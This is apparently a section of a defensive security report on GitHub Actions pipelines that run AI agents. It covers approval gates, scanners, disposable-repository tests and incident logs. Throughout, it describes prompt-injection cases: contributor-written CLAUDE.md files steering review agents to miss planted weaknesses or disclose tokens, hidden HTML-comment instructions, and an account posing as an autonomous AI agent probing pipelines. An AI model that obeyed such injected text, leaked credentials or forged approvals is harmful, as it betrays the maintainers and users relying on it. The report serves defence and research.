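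Actor rules are hardest to apply to a public issue sorter. A rule that lists only maintainers would block the people whose reports the sorter should handle, and it would probably also stop the tests on outside contributors' pull requests. Administrators can exempt the sorter and apply the rule to other workflow files, but the sorter's safety then depends on the limits on its credentials and output.

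Moving rules into the settings also means reviewers can no longer judge a pipeline from its files alone. The rules are only as secure as the accounts that can change them. An attacker with admin rights over a repository, like those Wiz obtained in CodeBreach, could presumably relax any policy set there. Rules set for the whole organisation are harder to remove, unless they apply only to repositories with a certain property and the attacker can change that property.

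### Safer checkout defaults

GitHub's block on fetching fork code, introduced in version 7 of its checkout component, also covers some `workflow_run` runs, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026). Version 1 doesn't have the block.

Unlike an event rule, this protection is part of the workflow, so anyone who can edit the file can turn it off with an input called `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`. The input's name at least makes exceptions easy to find in a search. TechRepublic recommends recording a purpose and an owner for each use.

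The default helps most when a maintainer makes an honest mistake, such as copying an old example. GitHub says the default blocks one of the most common vulnerable patterns in Actions.

Lockfiles protect against moved version tags like those in the Trivy attack, and GitHub lets administrators enforce them with a "Require lockfile" policy. However, workflows keep running a vulnerable version of an agent action until someone updates the lockfile, even if a fix has been released. Dependabot includes the new lockfile entry when it proposes an update, but a maintainer still has to merge the pull request.

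### Runs that GitHub holds for approval

Since 28 July 2026, GitHub has held a workflow run in a public repository if it considers the run potentially malicious. The run doesn't start until a collaborator with write access approves it in a logged-in web session. The hold needs no configuration, but it isn't available on GitHub Enterprise Server.

GitHub introduced the hold because attackers were using stolen credentials to push malicious workflow files. Requiring a web session for approval helps against that attack because a thief who has only an access token can push the file but can't approve the run. It would help less if the thief could log in to the account, because the account already has the write access that approval requires.

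GitHub hasn't published how it decides that a run is suspicious or how often it is wrong, so maintainers can't rely on the hold to catch a particular attack. The hold probably does little against prompt injection, because when a stranger's issue misleads an agent, the workflow file is still the one the maintainers wrote and the run starts as usual.

### Human approval as a gate

GitHub's hold is one of several gates that ask a person to decide, and they differ in what they hold back.

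| Approval | What waits | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Fork pull requests | Runs on some outside contributors' pull requests | Someone with write access |
| Held runs | Runs that GitHub considers suspicious | Someone with write access, in a web session |
| Protected environment | A job that uses the environment | Reviewers whom an administrator has named |
| CodeBuild comment approval | A build of a pull request | An authorised person, in a comment |
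| npm staged publishing | A new version of a package | Someone who confirms with a second login factor |

Houwing dates the approval requirement for first-time contributors' workflow runs to 2021. GitHub's *Managing workflow runs* states that maintainers with write access decide whether to approve them. By default, a person who has already had a change merged no longer needs approval, but administrators can extend the requirement to all outside contributors. Microsoft's *Control access and usage of actions in your enterprise* recommends against letting workflows from forks run automatically.

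This approval applies to ordinary `pull_request` runs, which are unprivileged anyway. Agents are most exposed when they run on `pull_request_target` or start from an issue or a comment, and the approval doesn't hold those runs.

A protected environment is more useful for those agents. The job waits until a named reviewer approves it and can't obtain the environment's secrets before then. The workflow file still sets the job's environment, so an attacker can delete that line, but the job then loses the secrets. Deleting an ordinary condition, by contrast, leaves the job's authority in place. GitHub issues the workflow token to every job, so a write job that uses that token would keep its permissions without the environment. A project that wants the approval to be binding should therefore store the write credential in the environment.

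AWS responded to CodeBreach by adding comment approval to CodeBuild. Wiz considers preventing untrusted builds from starting more robust than protecting the credentials in the build machine's memory, because an attacker who controls the machine's operating system can bypass that protection. Comment approval also replaces a permanent list of trusted accounts with a decision about each pull request.

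npm's staged publishing, introduced in May 2026, puts the decision at the very end. A workflow can submit a new version, but nobody can install it until a person approves it with a second login factor. The person who stole Cline's publishing token could not have released anything with that token alone under this arrangement. Projects have to turn it on themselves.

Requiring approvals also doesn't ensure human review if an agent can give them. According to Houwing, workflows could originally approve pull requests, and their approvals counted towards the number a branch required. In 2022 GitHub added a setting to prevent this, but left the permissive option on by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. While that option is on, a stranger might persuade a reviewing agent to approve the stranger's pull request. Projects that rely on human review should turn it off, even if they trust the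 agent to comment on code.

### What the approver has to see

A maintainer who approves a run based only on the contributor's name is repeating the identity check more slowly. Approval adds protection only if the approver can see what the run will read and what it will be able to do.

TechRepublic suggests that whoever reviews a held run should look at who started it, what changed in the workflow files, which permissions it requests, and whether it downloads or executes unfamiliar code. An agent needs a few more checks:

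- The approver should see the author of the material as well as the account that triggered the run, since a bot's name may hide an outsider's pull request.
- The text should appear as the agent will receive it, including anything that GitHub's formatted page hides.
- Changes to instruction files for agents deserve the same attention as changes to workflows.
- The screen should show the agent's tools, its credentials and where it can publish its answer.

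The approval should also be tied to the commit hash or time of the version the approver saw. Re-runs need the same care because GitHub lets people re-run a workflow for up to 30 days, and an agent that fetches the discussion again may read comments posted after the maintainer approved the first run.

Even a careful approver can miss code that a change brings in through a dependency. Wiz's pull request to the AWS toolkit fixed a real problem, but it also added a dependency on a new package containing the code that took the credential. A maintainer reading the changed lines would have seen only the fix and an unfamiliar package name. An approver should treat a new dependency as code they haven't read.

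### Whether approval is worth the delay

Isbarov and colleagues object that requiring approval withholds the automated service until a person acts, and restores the exposure once they approve. The agent then reads the same text with the same credentials as it would have without the gate. A maintainer who approves 40 issues in a row will probably stop reading them closely.

The objection is convincing for agents that sort reports, because a maintainer who has studied a report could also label it. A project would do better to limit the agent to a fixed list of labels and let it work without approval.

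The case against requiring human approval is weaker for an agent that edits code or publishes packages, where requests are rarer and mistakes do more harm. An attacker then has to deceive a person as well as the model, and can't try hundreds of variations in an afternoon without someone noticing. Refusing a run also removes the exposure, which no improvement to the model can guarantee. The approval gate may be worth having even if reviewers catch only the clumsier attempts, provided nobody treats it as a reason to give the agent broader credentials.

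Projects can also avoid part of the dilemma by moving the approval to after the agent has run. With safe outputs, a reviewer can approve the agent's proposal before the write job applies it. Judging a specific result is easier than guessing how a model will react to a long discussion, and the project still saves time because the agent writes the draft. This approval doesn't protect anything the agent can disclose while it runs, such as its model key, so projects still need to limit the agent's tools and network access.

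### A rollout order for many repositories

An organisation that enforces all its rules at once will probably break legitimate automation and then have to grant hurried exceptions. Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026) reports that the Python Software Foundation's developers advise setting up a policy and checking what it would block before enforcing it. They have applied such policies to the foundation's three GitHub organisations. On GitHub's Team and Enterprise plans, one policy can cover every repository, but on the Free plan administrators have to set it for each one. Astral, which makes development tools for Python, also forbids many of the most dangerous GitHub Actions triggers, so even a busy open-source company can manage without them.

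For an organisation that runs agents, the following order puts the changes that remove the most risk for the least disruption first:

1. Use GitHub's insights to find the workflows that the default rule on `pull_request_target` affects. Move them to `pull_request` where possible, and allow the rest by file.
2. Turn off the option that lets workflows approve pull requests, and require approval for all outside contributors' fork runs. Neither change needs edits to workflow files.
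3. Add an event rule for the whole organisation that also leaves out `issue_comment`, `issues` and `workflow_run`, and run it in evaluate mode. A month is a sensible minimum, because some release workflows run rarely.
4. Enforce the rule first in repositories where it would have blocked nothing. In the others, repair each workflow before granting it an exception, and record who is responsible for the exception.
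5. Add actor rules to workflows that deploy, publish or let an agent edit code. List Apps individually, and leave Dependabot out unless the workflow needs it.
6. Move publishing keys and agents' write credentials into protected environments, and name reviewers who have time to read what they approve.
7. Require lockfiles once each workflow has one and someone is responsible for merging updates to the agent actions.

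Within each step, administrators should start with repositories that can publish packages or reach cloud accounts. If evaluate mode isn't available, they can enforce the rule briefly at a quiet time and see which runs fail, as GitHub did in its two trials in November.

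## Auditing a pipeline and testing its gates

Setting sensible rules for a project's agents requires knowing what those agents already do. An audit is easiest one agent at a time. For each agent, the reviewer lists what can start it, who can pass its gate, what it reads, which credentials it can reach and what happens to its answer. The reviewer then scans the workflow files, runs tests in a disposable repository and checks the logs.

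### Listing the agent runs

Trail of Bits' *agentic actions auditor*, a set of instructions for reviewing workflows that run AI agents, begins by collecting the files in the repository's `.github/workflows` folder and comparing each step with a list of known AI actions. This finds most agents quickly, but it can miss an agent that a shell step starts through its command-line program, or one inside a reusable workflow in another repository. Searching for the names of model keys catches some of these. GitHub's ai-inference action can run without a separate key, so the reviewer should also search for the `models: read` permission.

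| What to list | What a finding looks like |
|---|---|
| Agent runs | A shell step starts an agent that nobody had recorded |
| Triggers | A gate covers comments, but a nightly job reads the same issues without one |
| Gates | A condition trusts `github.actor`, or an allow list contains a wildcard |
| Readable content | The agent loads instructions from a contributor's branch |
| Credentials | A job that only labels issues has `id-token: write` |
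| Outputs | A later job puts the agent's answer into a shell command |

A reviewer can find some problems only by comparing two rows. Google published an example workflow in which Gemini read a batch of issues and a second job applied the labels it returned. The second job checked the labels but not the issue numbers, so a stranger's issue could change the labels on an issue or pull request outside the batch. Wang and colleagues found more than 100 workflows based on this example. Google has since updated the example, but projects that copied the old version must repair their own copies.

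A gate can also be text in a discussion. Some projects coordinate their agents with hidden markers in HTML comments. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) found 47 markers, across 10 projects, that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a bypassed check. Anyone who can comment can type such a marker. They did not examine whether the programs that read the markers check who wrote them, so a reviewer who finds a marker should test whether the program that reads it does.

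### What scanners detect

Several scanners look for the condition that lets an outsider pass as Dependabot. The rule in zizmor checks the `if` condition of each ordinary job and step for an equality test between a field that names the actor and a name ending in `[bot]`. It also recognises four numeric IDs connected with Dependabot and Renovate. The rule reports the test with high confidence if it can make the whole condition true by itself, and with medium confidence if something else must also be true. For most workflows with a single trigger, zizmor can rewrite the condition to check the author.

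The source code of version 1.25.0 shows how much depends on the way the maintainer wrote the condition:

| What the workflow contains | Result from the bot rule |
|---|---|
| `github.actor == 'dependabot[bot]'` | Reported, high confidence |
| The same test joined to another with `&&` | Reported, medium confidence |
| `github.event.sender.login == 'dependabot[bot]'` | Not reported |
| `github.actor != 'dependabot[bot]'` | Not reported |
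| `contains(fromJSON('["dependabot[bot]"]'), github.actor)` | Not reported |
| Dependabot in the Claude action's `allowed_bots` | Not reported |

The third and fifth rows have the same weakness as the first. The fourth lets an outsider get a job skipped. The rule doesn't cover `contains()`, although according to a comment in the code it probably should. It also doesn't check the trigger, so it reports the condition even in an unprivileged `pull_request` run where little can go wrong.

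According to zizmor's *Audit Rules*, a separate rule reports `pull_request_target` and `workflow_run` as dangerous triggers. zizmor's *Release Notes* mention an exception for workflows that only call GitHub's own labelling action. zizmor's developers reject the common advice that these triggers are safe if the workflow never runs the contributor's code, because attackers can often get code to run in less obvious ways. But the rule doesn't cover issues and comments, which start most agents, so a clean scan is little evidence that an agent that sorts issues is safe.

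Other scanners have similar checks. BoostSecurity's poutine looks for workflows that merge a pull request because `github.actor` is a trusted bot, and Sonar has a rule against trusting that field on events such as `pull_request_target`. Octoscan comes from Synacktiv, where Vincent worked on the Dependabot flaw. Vincent's false alarm about Homebrew showed that someone has to read the workflow after a warning as well as after a clean result.

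A scanner that reads only workflow files can't find a faulty gate inside an action's code. The Claude action once approved every name ending in `[bot]`, and a workflow that used it could look the same before and after Anthropic's fix. The reviewer has to look up which version of the action runs and check it against the maker's security notices. For a little-known action, someone should read the code that decides who is approved.

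The scanner needs checking too. According to zizmor's release notes, version 1.27.0 printed to its logs any GitHub credentials it had been given, and version 1.28.0 fixed this. Versions since 1.25.0 check for dangerous uses of GitHub App tokens, which is useful when listing credentials.

### Tracing a stranger's text through a workflow

Wang and colleagues built a scanner called TaintAWI, described in May 2026, that follows data instead of looking for particular conditions. This method, taint analysis, marks everything an outsider can control and traces where it goes:

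1. A language model examines each AI action and records which inputs become prompts, which outputs contain the model's answer, and which settings restrict callers.
2. TaintAWI turns each workflow into a graph that connects its jobs, steps and values.
3. It marks text such as issue titles and comments as tainted, and follows it to an agent's prompt.
4. It treats the resulting answer as tainted too, and follows it into later scripts.
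5. It discards any path that a gate closes to outsiders.

Among 13,392 workflows, TaintAWI found 881 with a tainted path, 362 of which had effective gates. The action's own access check protected 335 of those, while a check in the workflow file protected only 56 (29 had both). The researchers reviewed the remaining 519 reports by hand and judged 496 (95.6 per cent) exploitable. Other people had already reported 153 of these, and 343 were previously unknown.

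"Exploitable" here means a reviewer agreed the path was open. Wang and colleagues don't describe attacking live copies of the workflows, and they acknowledge that some reported paths may fail in practice because a secret is unavailable or the workflow no longer runs. They prioritised 187 of the new cases, but 102 of those repositories had no private channel for reporting a flaw. Maintainers answered 26 reports and accepted or fixed 24 of them.

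The count of 21 actions out of 1,033 that let maintainers control who can call them may be too low. It covers only the settings an action exposes, so an action that always refuses outsiders, with no setting to change this, could be counted as having no control. The language model also left a field empty if it was unsure. The researchers checked the most widely used actions completely by hand, so any undercount should mainly affect less popular ones.

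TaintAWI can also miss exposed agents. It starts from text that the workflow itself passes along, so it would miss an agent that receives only an issue number from the workflow and fetches the text itself. A stranger could still mislead the sorter that RyotaK examined, which worked this way, although Wang and colleagues recommend the arrangement as safer.

Dividing the confirmed cases by the number of workflows that use each action gives a rough measure of how much a built-in gate helps:

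| Action | Workflows | Confirmed cases | Share | Built-in gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-code-action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |
| codex-action | 492 | 14 | 2.8% | Yes |
| claude-code-base-action | 227 | 20 | 8.8% | No |
| run-gemini-cli | 244 | 31 | 12.7% | No |
| ai-inference | 795 | 393 | 49.4% | No |

The pattern suggests that built-in gates help, but they aren't the whole explanation. Claude's share may be low partly because many of its agents fetch their own material. Copying made the problem worse for ai-inference. GitHub's official template for summarising new issues put the model's answer directly into a shell command, and 93 of TaintAWI's 519 reports came from copies of it. GitHub corrected the template in February 2026, but that didn't fix the copies.

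General-purpose scanners did much worse on these cases. CodeQL raised 1,486 alerts and found 76 of the 496 cases, even after the researchers specified which inputs were prompts. The comparison favours TaintAWI because it counts only cases that TaintAWI had found. In a sample of 400 reports made only by the other tools, the researchers found 13 real cases that TaintAWI had missed.

### Testing the gates in a disposable repository

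A live test can reveal behaviour that reading the workflow file can't, such as whether GitHub starts the workflow at all. Isbarov and colleagues automated such tests in GitInject, a framework first described in June 2026 and later revised. For each run, it creates a new repository, installs the workflow, opens an issue or pull request, waits for the run to finish, checks the result and deletes the repository. Where possible, it checks what changed on GitHub instead of relying on the agent's account, since a misled agent could report that nothing had happened.

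Maintainers can test a copy of their own pipeline in the same way. The copy should contain fake secrets with recognisable values and a model key with a low spending limit. It also needs the original's settings, because a repository outside the organisation doesn't inherit the organisation's rules.

A gate must be tested from an account with no role in the repository. In one experiment, an attack on an agent that repairs failing tests worked all five times from the repository owner's account. When the attack came from an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because its condition used a field that GitHub leaves empty for forks. If the attack had been tested only from the owner's account, the audit would have reported a serious vulnerability that no outsider could exploit.

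| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| An account with no role opens an issue | The agent starts only if the project meant to admit the public |
| An App that the project never installed opens an issue | The gate refuses it |
| The sender's ID contains an approved ID | The gate refuses it |
| A listed bot is the actor, but an outsider opened the pull request | The gate refuses it |
| A maintainer re-runs a job that the gate refused | The gate refuses it again |
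| Someone edits a comment after the maintainer's request | The agent doesn't receive the edited comment |

Some of these situations are hard to set up on GitHub. A reviewer can instead run the gate's code on saved event data, as CodeAnt did when it tested the Claude action's time cutoff.

One run per case is usually enough to test a gate that applies a fixed rule, because the same input always gets the same answer. It is much harder to establish whether a text misleads a model. Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack five times, and calculate that five failures are still consistent with a success rate as high as 43 per cent. By the same formula, lowering that limit to 5 per cent would take 73 failures in a row, and the result would apply only to that wording and model. A more useful test replaces the agent with a short script that attempts actions the agent shouldn't be able to take, such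 as reading a fake key or editing another issue. If the script fails, a misled agent with the same tools and credentials should fail too.

### Instruction files from unmerged branches

Coding agents read instruction files in the repository and treat them as the project's own guidance. These files are called `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` or `GEMINI.md`, depending on the product. When a workflow fetches a pull request for review, it may fetch the contributor's version of the file, which lets an outside contributor write instructions for the agent reviewing their own code.

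This was the most serious weakness Isbarov and colleagues found. They tried eleven attacks on five workflows, using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack applied to every workflow, so they tested 23 combinations, of which 15 succeeded. Each provider's agent was open to at least one high-severity attack.

The same model could resist a request in a pull request's description but obey it in an instruction file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all four attacks in issues and descriptions but followed both of those in `CLAUDE.md`. In one, the file told the model to leave certain security checks to another team, and the model overlooked a planted weakness that it had reported without the file. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both. Newer models may do better, but two attacks per model are too few to show a trend.

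A gate that checks who started the run doesn't prevent this if a maintainer asks for the review, so the audit has to establish which branch each instruction file comes from. Both attacks on Claude worked on GitLab as well as GitHub, and in a review agent on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

Simulators missed most of the attacks that succeeded in live tests. Isbarov and colleagues compared three existing simulators with live results for 69 combinations of attack, model and task, of which 14 succeeded. AgentDojo missed the fewest successes, 10 of the 14, and wrongly predicted success for 8 of the other 55 combinations. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted failure every time, so they missed all 14, but they were right more often overall than AgentDojo because most attacks failed. None of the three was designed to reproduce a runner, with its stored credentials and network limits.

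### What the countermeasures cost

Isbarov and colleagues also measured how each defence affected nine attacks that arrive through pull requests and five ordinary review tasks.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks that still worked (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| `persist-credentials: false` | 5 | 6 |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Removing Markdown files from the fetched code | 4 | 3 |
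| The three defences above together | 4 | 2 |
| Refusing authors outside a trusted list | 4 | 0 |
| All four defences together | 3 | 0 |
| Letting the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |

The first defence, a setting that keeps the workflow token off the disk, is the obvious place to start because it had no drawbacks. When the setting is missing, zizmor now reports a lower severity for workflows that use version 6 or later of the checkout component, which stores the token in a less exposed place. The lower severity isn't justified for a job that runs an agent, because the Claude workflow in GitInject's tests used version 6 and an instruction file still got the agent to disclose the token.

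Removing Markdown files blocks many of the attacks, but it also stops the agent from reviewing documentation. It is also incomplete, because Gemini's command-line agent can load custom commands from another file format. The more general fix is to keep every file that configures the agent out of untrusted branches, though maintainers then have to update the list of files whenever the agent's maker adds a new kind.

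Two attacks still worked against the three less restrictive defences. One used the pull request's description to influence the review, and the other made the agent waste money on a very long input. Each pull request with such an input cost $0.32 if the model refused the request and $1.11 if it complied. Refusing unknown authors stopped both attacks, but it also rules out automatic reviews of their contributions, which some projects want.

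The last row shows why the reviewer should consider more than merge rights. An agent that can't merge may still leak a token or give a bad change a favourable review, which a maintainer may believe.

### Reviewing the logs after an attempt

In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper of the monitoring company Datadog describe a case in which logs established how far an attacker had got. From 27 February to 2 March 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw, which presented itself as an autonomous AI agent, looked for weak pipelines on GitHub. It opened 16 pull requests and two issues and posted eight comments, across nine repositories and six organisations. Two of the repositories belonged to Datadog.

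The attack that succeeded at Datadog exploited a workflow that inserted the names of changed files into a shell script, and didn't involve the company's AI agent. This is the same mistake elementary-data made with comment text. Datadog's scanner raised an alert within about half a minute of the first pull request. A second attempt 18 minutes later ran code in the pipeline, and Datadog merged a fix that afternoon.

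The account then opened two issues that tried to make a Claude-based sorter label every open issue and change the file that lists who is responsible for the code. In both runs, Claude identified the attempt and continued with its normal task. Two refusals are weak evidence of safety, but Datadog also confirmed that a successful attack on the sorter would not have reached sensitive secrets and could not have changed the code.

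Datadog's incident procedure includes checking which secrets the workflow could reach, what its token allowed, and whether an attacker could have replaced source code or releases. The audit log showed that the attacker had used the token to push a new branch and a harmless commit. The token had write access to the code, but the damage was small because Datadog's organisation-wide rules protected the main branch and the version tags.

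In a routine review, the reviewer can check the agent's log for worrying signs, such as a shell command during a labelling task, a request for a file outside the project, or a comment in a thread other than the one that started the run. The reviewer should also check the repository's records for unfamiliar branches and for runs that a bot started on an outsider's pull request.

Searching the text of issues for attacks is less productive. Nakibly and Babo used language models to find hidden instructions on GitHub and then reviewed the results by hand. Of the 1,019 items labelled as attacks that reached this review, only 32 were real. Deleting a confirmed attack is still worthwhile, because closing an issue leaves its text where an agent can read it. Of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo eventually confirmed in issues and pull requests, 34 were still online and unchanged on 10 November 2026.

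### How often attackers try

Those 43 attacks come from the largest count of real attempts so far. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text in HTML comments. Their data include every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, and a less complete archive going back to August 2025. After removing text from projects' own templates, they reviewed the remaining 5,251 candidates one by one and confirmed 2,281 hidden texts aimed at AI agents.

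| Purpose of the hidden text | Number |
|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 |
| Restricting or identifying agents | 345 |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 |

Attacks therefore appeared in about one item in 3.3 million. The most common aim was to steal secrets, in 19 cases. In another 16, the attacker tried to use the agent for their own purposes, and in 8 they tried to forge its verdict.

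The true number of attacks is higher, because the count leaves out instructions in visible text, code and commit messages. The two issues aimed at Datadog's sorter, for example, aren't among the 43, and their instructions were not in HTML comments. However, 11 of the 43 came from one account, which posted the same bait in 11 of its own repositories on a single day.

Most of the attacks would probably fail against a good model. Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 against five models with simulated tools, and four of the models carried out none. The fifth, the small and fast GPT-5.6 Luna, carried out 8 fully or partly, 7 of which targeted issue sorters. This matters because a project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a cheap model. None of the attacks worked once the researchers removed the HTML comments. Each model gave only one response per attack, so the test can't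 rule out occasional successes.

### Exploitable pipelines and actual attacks

TaintAWI's results and the count of hidden texts measure different things. Wang and colleagues judged 496 of 13,392 workflows exploitable, or 3.7 per cent. The hidden-text figure, one in 3.3 million, is a share of issues, pull requests and comments, most of which are probably in projects that run no agent. Multiplying the two figures wouldn't give the chance that someone attacks a particular pipeline.

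The chance of attracting an attack varies greatly between projects. Of the 43 attacks, 19 targeted repositories owned by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the target agent's real tools or output fields, which suggests that the attacker had read the workflow first. Nakibly and Babo found 32 attacks in the four months with complete data. Excluding the bait issues, that is about five a month. A small project with an exploitable sorter may well go years without being attacked.

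Attack rates can change faster than maintainers repair workflows. hackerbot-claw targeted nine repositories in four days, and an automated attacker can search for a newly published flaw with little effort. Maintainers should therefore prioritise repairs by what an outsider could do, even if nobody has tried it yet. An exploitable workflow that can publish a package needs fixing immediately, while one that can only choose from three harmless labels can wait.
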